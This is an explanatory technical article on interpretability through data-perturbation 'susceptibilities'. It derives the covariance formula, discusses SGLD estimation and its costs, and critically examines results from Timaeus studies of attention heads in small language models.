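# Perturbing whole data distributions or single examples to interpret neural networks

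## What does it mean to perturb a network's training data and measure the response?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. One branch does this by calculating how each part of the network would respond to a small hypothetical change in the training data, called a perturbation. Parts that respond differently to the same change probably do different jobs. The change can be as narrow as a little more weight on one word in one document, or as broad as a shift of the whole training set toward computer code. Most of the evidence comes from one research group, Timaeus, which published it in 2025 and 2026 and worked mainly with small language models.

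### Tokens, sources and weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, spaces or punctuation marks. At every position it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The loss on a token in context is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss over a large body of text.

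Here that text comes from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of labelled data sources that Leo Gao and colleagues released in 2020. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the central study in this literature, used samples from thirteen of these sources, including code from GitHub, web pages, patent backgrounds, court opinions, mathematics problems, English Wikipedia and emails from the Enron corporation.

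The models are transformers, which process text in layers that each contain several attention heads. For every position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then carries information from the heavily weighted positions forward into the prediction. A "component" in this work is usually a head, though it could be any chosen subset of the network's parameters.

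The average loss counts every token in context equally. Upweighting an example gives it slightly more weight in that average. For example, a Python file from GitHub might contain the line `print(total)`. The context is everything in the file up to and including `total`, and the next token is the closing bracket. A narrow perturbation adds a little weight to the loss on that bracket after that context, without changing the weight on the file's other closing brackets.

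A broad perturbation, or mixture shift, changes the proportions of the training data. To add more code, it replaces the training distribution q with (1 − h)q + hq', where q' is the distribution of text in GitHub and h is small. Baker and colleagues set h to 0.1 in their experiments, so the new mixture has nine parts ordinary training text to one part code. The Pile already contains GitHub files, so the shift increases their existing share. If code made up 5 per cent of the original text, it would make up 14.5 per cent of the new mixture. Brackets, indentation, variable names and English comments gain weight together, and most other text loses a little.

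The phrase "single example" can mean different things. In a study of document classification, it may mean a whole document with its label. In language modelling, it may mean a sequence, the block of text that the model processes in one pass, or it may mean one token in context, as it does in the studies of network components. A sequence of 1,024 tokens contains 1,023 examples in this last sense, because every token after the first is a separate prediction.

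### Reading structure from a weak push

"Response" has a technical meaning here, borrowed from physics. A magnetic material contains many tiny magnets, called spins, which point one way or another and influence their neighbours. A weak external field shifts the material's total magnetisation in proportion to the field's strength. This is called linear response, and the constant of proportionality is the magnetic susceptibility. It is positive when the spins line up with the field and negative when the material opposes it. Susceptibility depends on how the material is organised inside, and we can measure it with a magnet and an instrument even though we can't inspect every spin.

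Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, use a simulation to show how much such measurements can reveal. They took a 20-by-20 grid of spins in which neighbours tend to align, divided down the middle by a wall of missing spins with a single gap. They then calculated how each half would respond to a weak field on one spin in the left half. At intermediate temperatures, the left half responded more than 25 times as strongly as the right.

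The second grid had three regions. A wall separated regions B and C, and both were open to region A. Each region had two probe spins, so the simulation produced a table of responses for six probes by three regions. Every probe had its strongest effect on its own region (values of about 25 to 41). Probes in B and C had a moderate effect on A (11 to 16) and almost none across the wall (0 to 1). The two probes in A had different effects because one was nearer to B and the other nearer to C. One could work out which regions touch from the table alone.

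Elliott and Murfet built the walls themselves, so they knew what the table should contain. The first grid also shows that a measurement can miss a wall under some conditions. Near the critical temperature, at which the whole grid begins to order itself, so much influence passed through the gap that the two halves responded about equally.

In the neural-network version, the weights replace the spins, the loss replaces the energy, and the data perturbation replaces the field. The magnetisation of a region becomes an observable, a number computed from the weights. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues used the rise in loss when that head's weights move away from their trained values while all other weights stay fixed. They averaged this over a localised posterior, a probability distribution over weights near the trained ones that favours weights with low loss. *Patterning* (2026), a later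 paper in the same programme, describes the average as the head's "slack", meaning how far its weights can vary before the loss rises much. The susceptibility is the change in this average per unit of data perturbation. It is called a per-token susceptibility when the probe is one token in context and a source-level susceptibility when the probe is a whole source.

This number can indicate what a head does. Suppose a head helps to predict closing brackets. Changes to its weights that make closing brackets less probable will then tend to raise the loss on ordinary text as well, because ordinary text contains brackets for which the model needs that head. Baker and colleagues call this pattern, in which the two losses rise together, expression. If the head favours a competing continuation, the losses tend to move in opposite directions, which they call suppression. If the head has no part in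 bracket prediction, the losses show little connection. Expression and suppression are both interpretations of a correlation, however. A head may respond to a bracket because it handles something that usually occurs with brackets, and one number is not enough to distinguish this from handling the bracket itself.

Researchers can estimate these values without retraining the network, from how losses vary together around its current state, just as a physicist can infer a material's response to a weak field from its spontaneous fluctuations. This makes the method computationally practical, but it also limits what "response" means. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which studies what networks do when training actually continues, points out that susceptibilities are averages estimated by sampling. They therefore provide no independent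 training runs whose variability could show whether a response is reproducible.

### How this differs from ablation and from editing the input

Ablation is the more familiar way to find out what a part of a network does. Researchers run the network on some text, overwrite the output of one attention head, and record how much the loss rises. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compared overwriting with zeros, with the head's average output, and with its output on a different text. Having no theoretical basis for choosing among these is a weakness of ablation, though the three gave broadly similar curves over training in their tests. Ablation generally takes less computation.

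Ablating an attention head drastically changes the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular text). Perturbing the training data instead changes the weights slightly and leaves the head in place. Earlier research found that later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated head, which hides the head's normal contribution. Small changes to the trained weights keep the network closer to its usual operation, although this alone does not make the resulting measurements easier to interpret.

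Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the change in loss after zero ablation, for two heads on GitHub code and on mathematics problems, and found negligible correlation. In a legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in one head's susceptibilities but not at all in its ablation scores. This is good evidence that susceptibilities aren't just an indirect measure of ablation effects, but it doesn't show that they are a better guide to a head's function. The comparison also used zero ablation, the crudest of the three versions of ablation.

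Perturbing the training data also differs from editing the input. A researcher can delete a bracket from a prompt and see how the prediction changes, or draw a heatmap of the input words that mattered most. Both methods keep the weights fixed and describe one pass through a trained network. Upweighting a bracket in the training data changes which weight settings give a low loss, while the prompt stays the same.

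### From influential cases to responsive components

Statisticians perturbed single examples long before anyone applied the technique to language models. Cook and Weisberg noted in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980) that a few cases can strongly sway a least-squares fit, so the fitted model may reflect the oddities of those cases more than the overall relationship. An influence function helps analysts find these cases by measuring how an estimate changes when one case gets more weight.

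Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to neural networks. Their method approximates how the trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly more, and how that would change a particular prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language tasks and explains that if a training example has a positive score for a prediction, removing it should lower the model's confidence in that prediction. The calculation requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

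Bayesian versions of influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. They replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over weights, and measure the influence of one example on another as a covariance, which is how much the losses on the two examples vary together across that distribution. Elliott and Murfet trace the underlying identity through several decades of Bayesian statistics and through physics. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates the covariance for neural networks and extends the method to single tokens. It samples nearby weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent.

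All of these methods relate training examples to predictions. Work on a model's components came from a different line of research. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated how complex each attention head of a small model is from how much the loss rises under typical small changes to the head's weights. They then repeated the estimate with GitHub code in place of the usual training text. Two heads that had scored almost identically on ordinary text scored differently on code, and a separate check with ablations suggested that the higher-scoring one specialised in the punctuation-heavy repetitions common in programs.

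In April 2025, Baker and colleagues shifted the training data slightly instead of replacing it wholesale. They kept the Bayesian covariance but used whole data sources instead of single examples, and attention heads instead of predictions. Bayesian influence functions are then the special case in which the observable is the loss on a test example. The final version (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Follow-up work uses somewhat larger networks. For example, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens by the responses they produce in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model.

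### The main test model

Much of the detailed evidence concerns one small transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained for an earlier study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). It has about 3 million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. It is "attention-only", meaning it lacks the blocks of ordinary neurons that normally sit between attention layers. It takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and was trained for about 50,000 steps on a filtered subset of the Pile. Heads are labelled by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

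Its attraction as a test case is that researchers already had an account of what the sixteen heads do, reached without susceptibilities.

| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its role is unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text |
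| Multigram | The other eleven | Predict common token sequences, with or without gaps |

Induction is the best understood of these. If a text mentions "Kay Mann" once and "Kay" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Mann". It relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which records at each position which token came before. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "Kay" and copy it. Multigram heads instead store stock phrases, such as "years ago" or "neither … nor". Three of them (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) tend to specialize in closing brackets, quotation marks and similar pairs.

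These labels are useful for checking a new method, but they are rougher than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues ablated each head, collected the thousand tokens in context whose loss rose most, and labelled the head by the pattern that explained the most of them. For head 1:5, bracket-like patterns explained 98 per cent of those tokens. For head 0:7 the figure was only 23.4 per cent, and the label rests partly on manual inspection. The set of heads that develops also varies between training runs. Of four models with the same design, two developed a pair of induction heads and two developed only one.

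## How is a component's response to a data perturbation calculated?

The calculation starts from the weights that training produced, written w₀, and from the localised posterior around them.

### The localised posterior and the head's excess loss

Baker and colleagues give each weight setting w a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

L(w) is the average loss on the training distribution, and ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance from the trained weights. The product nβ sets how strongly a higher loss lowers the probability of a weight setting. Here n is a number of data points and β is an "inverse temperature", a term from physics. With β = 1 and an ordinary prior in place of the distance term, the distribution would be the standard Bayesian posterior. The experiments use nβ = 30, so if two weight settings are equally far from w₀ and their losses differ by 0.1, the one with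 the higher loss is about a twentieth as probable as the other.

The constant γ keeps the distribution close to w₀. Without it, the distribution would spread over every low-loss setting of the weights, including networks quite unlike the trained one, and sampling from it would be infeasible. The theory also assumes that w₀ is a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that this is only approximately true of a network at the end of training.

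With v for the weights of one attention head and u for all the others, the head's observable is its excess loss, L(u₀, v) − L(w₀). In the formal definition it is

φ(w) = δ(u − u₀)[L(w) − L(w₀)]

where the Dirac delta, δ(u − u₀), is an infinitely narrow spike that restricts the average to settings in which u has its trained value.

Baker and colleagues chose this observable because its average over changes to the head's weights alone, multiplied by nβ, is the complexity estimate that Wang and colleagues computed for each head in 2024. The susceptibility is therefore something like the rate at which a head's complexity changes as the data shift. The match is loose because a complexity estimate on shifted data would also use the shifted loss in the observable, while the susceptibility keeps the original loss.

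### From a derivative to a covariance

Let L' be the average loss on the probe distribution q'. An average loss is linear in the distribution it averages over, so the mixture (1 − h)q + hq' has the loss

L_h = (1 − h)L + hL' = L + h(L' − L)

Putting L_h in the place of L gives a perturbed posterior. If ⟨φ⟩_h is the average of the observable over that posterior, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

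To work this out, write the average as a ratio of two integrals over the weights, with π(w) standing for the localising factor exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²):

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ exp(−nβL_h) π dw ÷ ∫ exp(−nβL_h) π dw

Differentiating the exponential with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ(L' − L). By the quotient rule, the numerator contributes −nβ⟨φ(L' − L)⟩ and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨L' − L⟩, where brackets without a subscript are averages over the original posterior. Dividing by nβ leaves

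χ = −(⟨φ(L' − L)⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨L' − L⟩) = −Cov[φ, L' − L]

The minus sign appears because upweighting some data makes weight settings with a high loss on those data less probable. If the observable also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls.

The same formula gives both the broad and the narrow perturbation. If q' is the distribution of GitHub text, L' is the average loss on GitHub, and χ is the source-level susceptibility. If q' is a point mass, which puts all its probability on one token y after one context x, then L' is the loss on that token, ℓ(w) = −log p(y|x, w). The per-token susceptibility is therefore

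χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

When one token gains weight, everything else loses some, and subtracting L accounts for that loss. The subtraction also makes the per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution. Their average over a source's tokens is the susceptibility for that source.

The unit of h is arbitrary, and a step of h toward text very unlike the training data is a larger change than the same step toward similar text. Baker and colleagues therefore caution against reading much into differences in the size of susceptibilities across sources.

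### Comparison with influence functions

With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the classical influence function of a training example i on an observable φ is

−∇φ(w₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w₀)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how the example's loss changes with the weights, H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a displacement of the minimum, and ∇φ converts the displacement into a change in the observable. The Bayesian formula, used in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, follows from the same differentiation as above.

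| Quantity | Formula | Usual observable φ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical influence function | −∇φ(w₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w₀) | Loss on a query example |
| Bayesian influence function | −Cov[φ, ℓᵢ] | Loss on a query example |
| Per-token susceptibility | −Cov[φ, ℓ − L] | Excess loss of one component |

The subtraction of L and the scaling by nβ are matters of convention. What really separates the last two rows is the observable.

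Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss has a single minimum and H is invertible, then for large nβ the susceptibility equals the classical influence function divided by nβ, plus smaller terms. When the quantity being measured is a component's excess loss, its gradient is zero at the minimum, so the classical formula gives zero for every training example and the component's susceptibility comes entirely from the smaller terms.

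### A network with one weight

A network with a single weight w makes the point concrete. Let the training loss be L = w²/2 and let the posterior be normal with mean 0 and variance s², which is what the definition gives when nβ = 1/s² and there is no localising term. The probe loss is c(w − a)²/2, so c controls how steep the probe loss is and a is where it has its minimum. Then

L' − L = (c − 1)w²/2 − caw + ca²/2

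The constant at the end has no covariance with anything. The term −caw has no covariance with L either, because w³ averages to zero in a symmetric distribution. Since the variance of w² is 2s⁴, the remaining term gives

χ = −Cov[w²/2, (c − 1)w²/2] = −(c − 1)s⁴/2

For s² = 0.1 and c = 3, the susceptibility is −0.01. The steeper probe loss confines the weight more tightly, so its average excess loss falls. For c = 1, the susceptibility is 0 however large a is, even though the new data would then favour a different value of the weight.

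The displacement raises the average excess loss by an amount proportional to h², so the derivative at h = 0 is zero. Suppose that c = 1, a = 2 and h = 0.1. The minimum moves from 0 to 0.2, and the average excess loss rises from 0.05 to 0.07. If the observable is instead the weight itself, whose gradient is 1, the susceptibility is cas², or 0.2. Multiplying this by nβ = 10 and h = 0.1 correctly predicts that the average weight moves by 0.2. The susceptibility of the excess loss therefore reflects a change in steepness but not a displaced optimum, which an observable with a non-zero gradient can detect.

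Because real losses are not exact parabolas, Elliott and Murfet's version for many weights has an extra term that multiplies the gradient of the probe loss by the third derivatives of L. If the loss curves more sharply on one side of w₀ than on the other, a displacement moves the weight to where the curvature is different, and the excess loss then responds to first order.

Elliott and Murfet argue that the structured susceptibilities Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence of non-zero third derivatives. This doesn't seem to follow, because the third derivative of the one-weight loss is zero, yet probes with different values of c still give different susceptibilities. They set the steepness term aside because it averages to zero over the training distribution, but it can still be large for individual tokens and could produce structure by itself.

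### Estimating the covariance by sampling

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a neural network, so researchers use SGLD to draw weight settings from the localised posterior. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text and updates the head's weights by

v_new = v − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_batch(u₀, v) + γ(v − v₀)] + noise

where ε is the step size and the noise is normal with variance ε. The loss gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward their trained values, and the noise keeps them from settling.

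The estimator needs samples from two posteriors. The averages ⟨φ(L' − L)⟩ and ⟨φ⟩ both contain the Dirac delta, so they come from a head-only chain, in which v moves and u stays fixed. The average ⟨L' − L⟩ has no delta in it, so it comes from a separate full-network chain, in which every weight moves. The estimate is

−mean_head[φ(L' − L)] + mean_head[φ] × mean_full[L' − L]

where φ now stands for the plain excess loss, L(u₀, v) − L(w₀).

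This leaves out the density that the full posterior assigns to settings with u = u₀, a factor in the definition that would be difficult to estimate. Elliott and Murfet point out that this factor depends on the head and not on the probe, so it multiplies all of a head's susceptibilities equally. The raw sizes of two heads' values are therefore not comparable. Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes the factor and leaves the pattern across probes.

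Baker and colleagues ran four chains for each estimate, with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.001. They took 200 draws with batches of 64 sequences for whole sources, and 100 draws with batches of 16 for single tokens. In the single-token case, they measured about 164,000 tokens per source (160 texts with 1,023 predictions each).

The calculated response depends partly on these settings. Along a direction in which the loss has second derivative λ, the variance of the localised posterior is roughly 1/(nβλ + γ). With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the loss constrains the weights more than the localising term does only where λ is above 10. In flatter directions, the variance depends mostly on γ, which the researchers chose. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* acknowledges that there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose β and γ.

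For whole sources, Baker and colleagues did not use L' directly. They computed the loss on a mixture with one part in ten from the probe source and subtracted the ordinary loss. Because the loss is linear in the mixture,

(0.9L + 0.1L') − L = 0.1(L' − L)

and every source-level value comes out at exactly a tenth of what the formula with L' would give, apart from sampling error. A fraction of 0.01 would make it a hundredth.

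They preferred a small fraction because w₀ may be far from a minimum of the loss on, for example, mathematics problems alone. Because of the linearity, a small fraction changes only the scale of the covariance, so it doesn't solve this problem. It may also make the estimate noisier, because only about six sequences in a batch of 64 come from the probe source. The signal is then a tenth as large, while the random differences between batches stay about the same size.

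### What it costs

For one snapshot of a network, Baker and colleagues estimate that the computing time grows as

mC(T + kF)

where m is the number of components, C the number of SGLD draws (of the order of 100), T the time for one training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the time for one forward pass, meaning one run of the network without computing gradients. Each draw requires a training step to move the weights and then a forward pass on each probe dataset. The factor m is there because every head needs its own chain. Query losses are cheaper as observables, since the same full-network samples serve for every pair of examples.

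For the 3-million-parameter model, the source-level measurements at 29 points in training took about 20 hours on each of ten A100 graphics processors. The per-token measurements took 50 hours on each of sixteen A100s, even though they covered only one late point in training.

Baker and colleagues also measured all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Measuring a single snapshot cost around $2,000 for the smaller model and $5,000 for the larger one, or about $5 and $13 per head. They report that following a model through training, with snapshots spaced roughly logarithmically, typically costs about as much as training it. They expect no serious obstacle to scaling the method to 10 billion parameters, and suggest measuring only some of the heads to save money. They are less sure that the results will be easy to interpret at that size.

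### Reading the sign

Before interpreting per-token values, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean across tokens. They then read a negative value as expression (the token's loss and the overall loss rise together) and a positive value as suppression (the two move in opposite directions). (In their derivation the symbol ψ stands for the covariance, but in their table of interpretations it stands for minus the covariance.)

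After the subtraction, a susceptibility of zero means that the head affects a token as much as it affects the average token, not that it has no effect. In the one-weight network, an average token has c = 1 and a susceptibility of 0. A token whose loss doesn't depend on the weight has c = 0 and a susceptibility of +0.005, so the sign rule would classify it as suppressed. A token that becomes more probable as the weight moves away from its trained value, with c = −1, has a susceptibility of +0.01. Because both values are positive, the sign alone can't show whether the weight suppresses a token or has no effect on it.

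The use of two posteriors adds another complication. The estimate can be rearranged as

−Cov_head[φ, L' − L] + mean_head[φ] × (mean_full[L' − L] − mean_head[L' − L])

This covariance is computed entirely from the head-only chain, and it is the part of the response that fits the description of expression and suppression. The other part depends on how much more the probe loss rises, relative to the ordinary loss, when all the network's weights vary than when only the head's weights do. It arises because the perturbation also changes the probability that the other weights have their trained values.

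Suppose a network has two weights, v for the head and u for everything else, each with variance 0.1, and a training loss of (u² + v²)/2. A token with loss cu²/2 does not depend on the head's weight, but its susceptibility is still (c + 1)/400, which is 0.005 for c = 1 and 0.01 for c = 3. The head-only covariance is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the token's dependence on u.

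In a real network, this contribution affects every head in proportion to the head's average excess loss, so it could make heads with different functions look alike. The contribution varies from token to token, so subtracting the head's mean across tokens doesn't remove it. *Towards Spectroscopy* also subtracts each token's mean across components, which should remove much of it.

The interpretation of susceptibility signs has little outside support so far. Other researchers have identified neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens by directly affecting the network's output scores. In a preliminary comparison, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between those effects and the signs of susceptibilities.

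### What theory guarantees about the estimator

Susceptibility is defined using the true data distribution, but an experiment has only a finite sample. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the covariance computed from the sample converges in probability to its counterpart under the true distribution as nβ grows without limit and β shrinks toward zero. The growing nβ concentrates the posterior on settings with low loss, while the shrinking β limits the influence of random variation in the sample. Under somewhat stronger conditions on the data perturbation and the losses, the average error also goes to zero. The "singular" models in the title are those whose loss has degenerate minima, so H may have no inverse. Neural networks are generally singular.

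The result covers observables that contain a Dirac delta, so it applies to the excess loss of a head and to the combination of two posteriors. It assumes independent data points. Tokens from the same text are not independent, but one can treat whole sequences as the independent units. The result also assumes exact samples from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave out the errors that SGLD introduces through its finite step size, limited number of draws and correlation between successive draws. The guarantee also doesn't cover the missing density factor, because the theorem concerns the susceptibility without it.

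This kind of convergence is a weak guarantee for a head's excess loss. As nβ grows, the posterior concentrates where the excess loss is close to zero, so the true and estimated covariances both shrink toward zero. In the one-weight network, for example, the susceptibility is −(c − 1)/(2(nβ)²). Even an estimator that always returned zero would have an error that goes to zero in this limit. An experimenter needs the error to be small relative to the susceptibility, and the theorem doesn't bound this relative error, either in the limit or at nβ = 30.

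In a separate result, Elliott and Murfet show how an observable's posterior average changes as one example in the sample that defines the posterior gains weight. The rate of change is exactly −β times the covariance of that example's loss with the observable. This holds for any sample size and for singular models. Calculating the covariance still requires accurate posterior averages, so in practice the quality of the SGLD samples remains the main uncertainty.

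## How does the response to a whole source break down into responses to single tokens?

The loss on a source is the average of the losses on its tokens, and the covariance with an average is the average of the covariances. A head's response to a whole source is therefore the average of its responses to the tokens in that source.

### The averaging identity

Let q'(x, y) be the probability of drawing context x and next token y from the source, and let ℓ_xy be the loss on that token. The loss on the source is L' = Σ q'(x, y) ℓ_xy, where the sum runs over all pairs of context and token. The probabilities sum to 1, so the ordinary training loss L can move inside the sum:

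L' − L = Σ q'(x, y) (ℓ_xy − L)

Covariance is linear, which gives

χ = −Cov[φ, L' − L] = Σ q'(x, y) (−Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L]) = Σ q'(x, y) χ_xy

where χ_xy is the per-token susceptibility.

The proof requires only that the loss be an average over examples, so the identity is not specific to attention heads or language. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers to prompts. Each example there is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, rather than a token.

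According to *Patterning*, the per-token susceptibilities are the only numbers that satisfy the identity for every possible source, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The identity as written above also fixes that constant, because adding 1 to every token's value would add 1 to every source's value. So if researchers subtract a head's mean from its per-token values before analysing them, the average of the new values over each source differs from that source's susceptibility by that mean.

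### Do the estimates agree?

An experiment can show whether two sets of estimates are consistent, although it can't refute the identity itself. Baker and colleagues estimated the source-level and per-token values in separate sampling runs, then plotted the average per-token value against the source-level value for every head and every source.

The correlation was 0.958 and the fitted slope was 9.794. The expected slope was 10, because the one-in-ten mixtures make every source-level value a tenth as large. Random errors in the source-level values would flatten the line a little, so a slope just below 10 is unsurprising.

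A correlation of 0.958 means that the line accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance, so the agreement is good overall, but individual values can still differ noticeably. For head 0:1 on code, the per-token values imply a source response of −0.040, while the direct measurement was between −0.05 and −0.06. The check also can't reveal errors that both runs share. For example, both used the same nβ and γ, so a poor choice of either would distort both sets of estimates.

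### Why one head responds negatively to code

In the source-level measurements, head 0:1, one of the model's two previous-token heads, lies well below the other heads on code but not on court opinions or Hacker News discussions. To look for the reason, Baker and colleagues compared its per-token values with those of head 0:0, a multigram head. The code came from CodeParrot's collection of GitHub files, which is separate from the GitHub part of the Pile.

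For each head, they added up the positive and negative susceptibilities of about 163,000 tokens. The table also includes head 0:0 on web text, which is discussed in the next part of this section.

| Head and text | Positive total | Negative total | Difference | Average per token | Implied source response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0, code | +171,561 | −145,342 | +26,219 | +0.160 | +0.016 |
| 0:1, code | +139,458 | −205,255 | −65,797 | −0.402 | −0.040 |
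| 0:0, web | +128,026 | −130,095 | −2,069 | −0.013 | −0.0013 |

The last column is the average per token multiplied by 0.1, to match the scale of the source-level experiments. (The paper prints different sums for head 0:0, 17,816 for code and −966 for web text. These don't match its own totals, whereas the differences above do match its final values.)

On code, the two heads' negative totals differ by about 60,000 and their positive totals by about 32,000. Baker and colleagues concentrated on the negative totals and found that one token, a lone space as in indented code, contributed far more than any other. (The space before an ordinary word usually belongs to the word's first token.) The lone space occurred about 43,000 times, roughly a quarter of all the tokens. Its average susceptibility was −1.49 for head 0:0 and −1.89 for head 0:1.

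The difference of 0.40 per space, multiplied by 43,000 spaces, is about 17,000, a little under a third of the gap of 60,000 between the negative totals. The rest of the gap must come from other tokens, which the analysis doesn't identify. Spaces also can't explain the gap of 32,000 between the positive totals, because nearly all of their values are negative.

Leaving out the spaces raises the total for head 0:0 to about +90,000 and the total for head 0:1 to about +15,000. Both totals are now positive, so the spaces are enough to account for the negative sign of head 0:1's response. But the heads still differ by about 75,000, compared with 92,000 when the spaces are included.

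Baker and colleagues also argue that head 0:1 stands out on code because code has more spaces. Samples of the same size contained 32,000 spaces for court opinions and 16,000 for Hacker News. Comparing code with Hacker News gives this argument some support, but comparing it with court opinions gives very little. If the difference of 0.40 per space also held in court opinions, spaces would produce a gap of about 13,000 there, only 4,000 less than in code. Either the two heads respond more similarly to spaces in court opinions, or other tokens cause most of the contrast.

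The density factor that the estimator leaves out also differs between the two heads, and including it would change the figure of 17,000. But it couldn't make the heads' responses to code alike, because head 0:1 has the larger negative total and the smaller positive total.

One possible reason head 0:1 responds more strongly to spaces is that attending to the previous token should help predict the next space in a run of indentation. A total for all spaces can't test this, because it combines the spaces in indentation with those elsewhere.

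### Why web text produces almost no response

The implied response of head 0:0 to web text is less than a tenth of its response to code. Ignoring signs, though, the average per-token susceptibility is 1.58 for web text and 1.94 for code, which suggests that the head is involved with both. The overall response to web text is small because the positive and negative values cancel to within 1 per cent. Baker and colleagues compare this to the electric charge of an ordinary object, which is close to zero because enormous positive and negative charges balance.

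Random error could produce the same pattern, since noisy estimates scattered around zero would also have large positive and negative totals that cancel. The space token gives a rough idea of the size of this error. On code, its values for head 0:0 have a standard deviation of 0.52, which includes real differences between contexts and any error that varies from one space to the next. If other tokens have similar errors, noise alone is unlikely to produce an average size of 1.58, but tokens with more variable losses could be noisier.

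Per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution, so any source with the same make-up as the training text must have a response of zero. Baker and colleagues suggest that web text comes close to this because about 18 per cent of the Pile is from Common Crawl, the web archive from which this text was drawn.

The response to a source isn't necessarily small just because the source makes up a large share of the training data. If web text is 18 per cent of the data, the response to it and the response to everything else must sum to zero when each is weighted by its share. A web response of +1 would then require a response of about −0.22 from the rest, which is quite possible. The web response is small only if web text has roughly the same balance of positive and negative tokens as the training data as a whole.

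A susceptibility compares each token with the average token, so a response near zero suggests that web text depends on the head about as much as the average training text does. The head may still influence web text.

Even the sign of the web response is doubtful. The average of −0.013 per token is about three times the smallest standard error it could have if all 163,000 tokens were independent. The tokens came from only 160 texts, so the true standard error is probably larger. An error of only 0.013 per token in the zero point would also account for the whole web response, though it would barely alter the responses to code. Wang and colleagues found an offset of this kind in the reward-model study, where their estimated susceptibilities did not average exactly to zero over the training data, because they computed the losses on small batches.

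### One token with two uses

Averaging can also hide differences within a single token type. For the space token, the average seems a fair summary, since most values lie fairly close to it. For some other tokens, Baker and colleagues found that the values cluster around two separate peaks, with few in between.

The clearest example is the token "to" for head 0:0 in scientific papers from arXiv. Its susceptibility is typically positive when "to" is an ordinary English word and negative when it is part of a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. For example, `N \to \infty` prints an arrow between N and the infinity sign. The susceptibilities therefore form two peaks. An average over every "to" would fall between them and describe neither use, and it would change if the sample contained more equations. Baker and colleagues also found two peaks for the same head and token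 in GitHub code.

The slash behaves similarly for head 1:7, one of the induction heads. On Hacker News, slashes in web addresses are typically positive, while a second group of slashes is negative. Baker and colleagues describe the second group as "either/or" constructions, such as "saving/committing". This label is approximate, because their other example appears to be hashicorp/go-multierror, the name of a code repository.

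In the Enron emails, slashes in web addresses again form a positive peak. The other peak is closer to zero and contains many more tokens, including slashes in dates and in internal addresses such as "Kay Mann/Corp/Enron". The average for the slash therefore depends partly on what people use slashes for in each source, even if the head responds to web addresses the same way everywhere.

These are selected examples, and Baker and colleagues don't report how many of the model's 5,000 token types have two peaks. The effect extends beyond their small model to Pythia-14M, where *Towards Spectroscopy* finds separate groups of slashes for fractions, dates, and paths or web addresses.

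The per-token values also generally rise as the context gets longer, as Baker and colleagues found by averaging them at each context length. The rise is steepest for the multigram heads in the second layer, from about ten tokens onward. One possible explanation is that these heads tend to suppress repeated sequences, which become more common as the text goes on. All the texts in the per-token measurements have the same length, so position shouldn't bias comparisons between sources. But a source average still combines early tokens with late ones.

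### Common tokens can drown out important ones

A source average weights each kind of token by how often it occurs. In the code sample, spaces contribute about −0.39 to head 0:0's average per-token susceptibility. A kind of token that occurs once in every thousand tokens would need an average susceptibility of −390 to contribute as much. If a head specialises in a rare construction, the response to a whole source may therefore show little sign of it.

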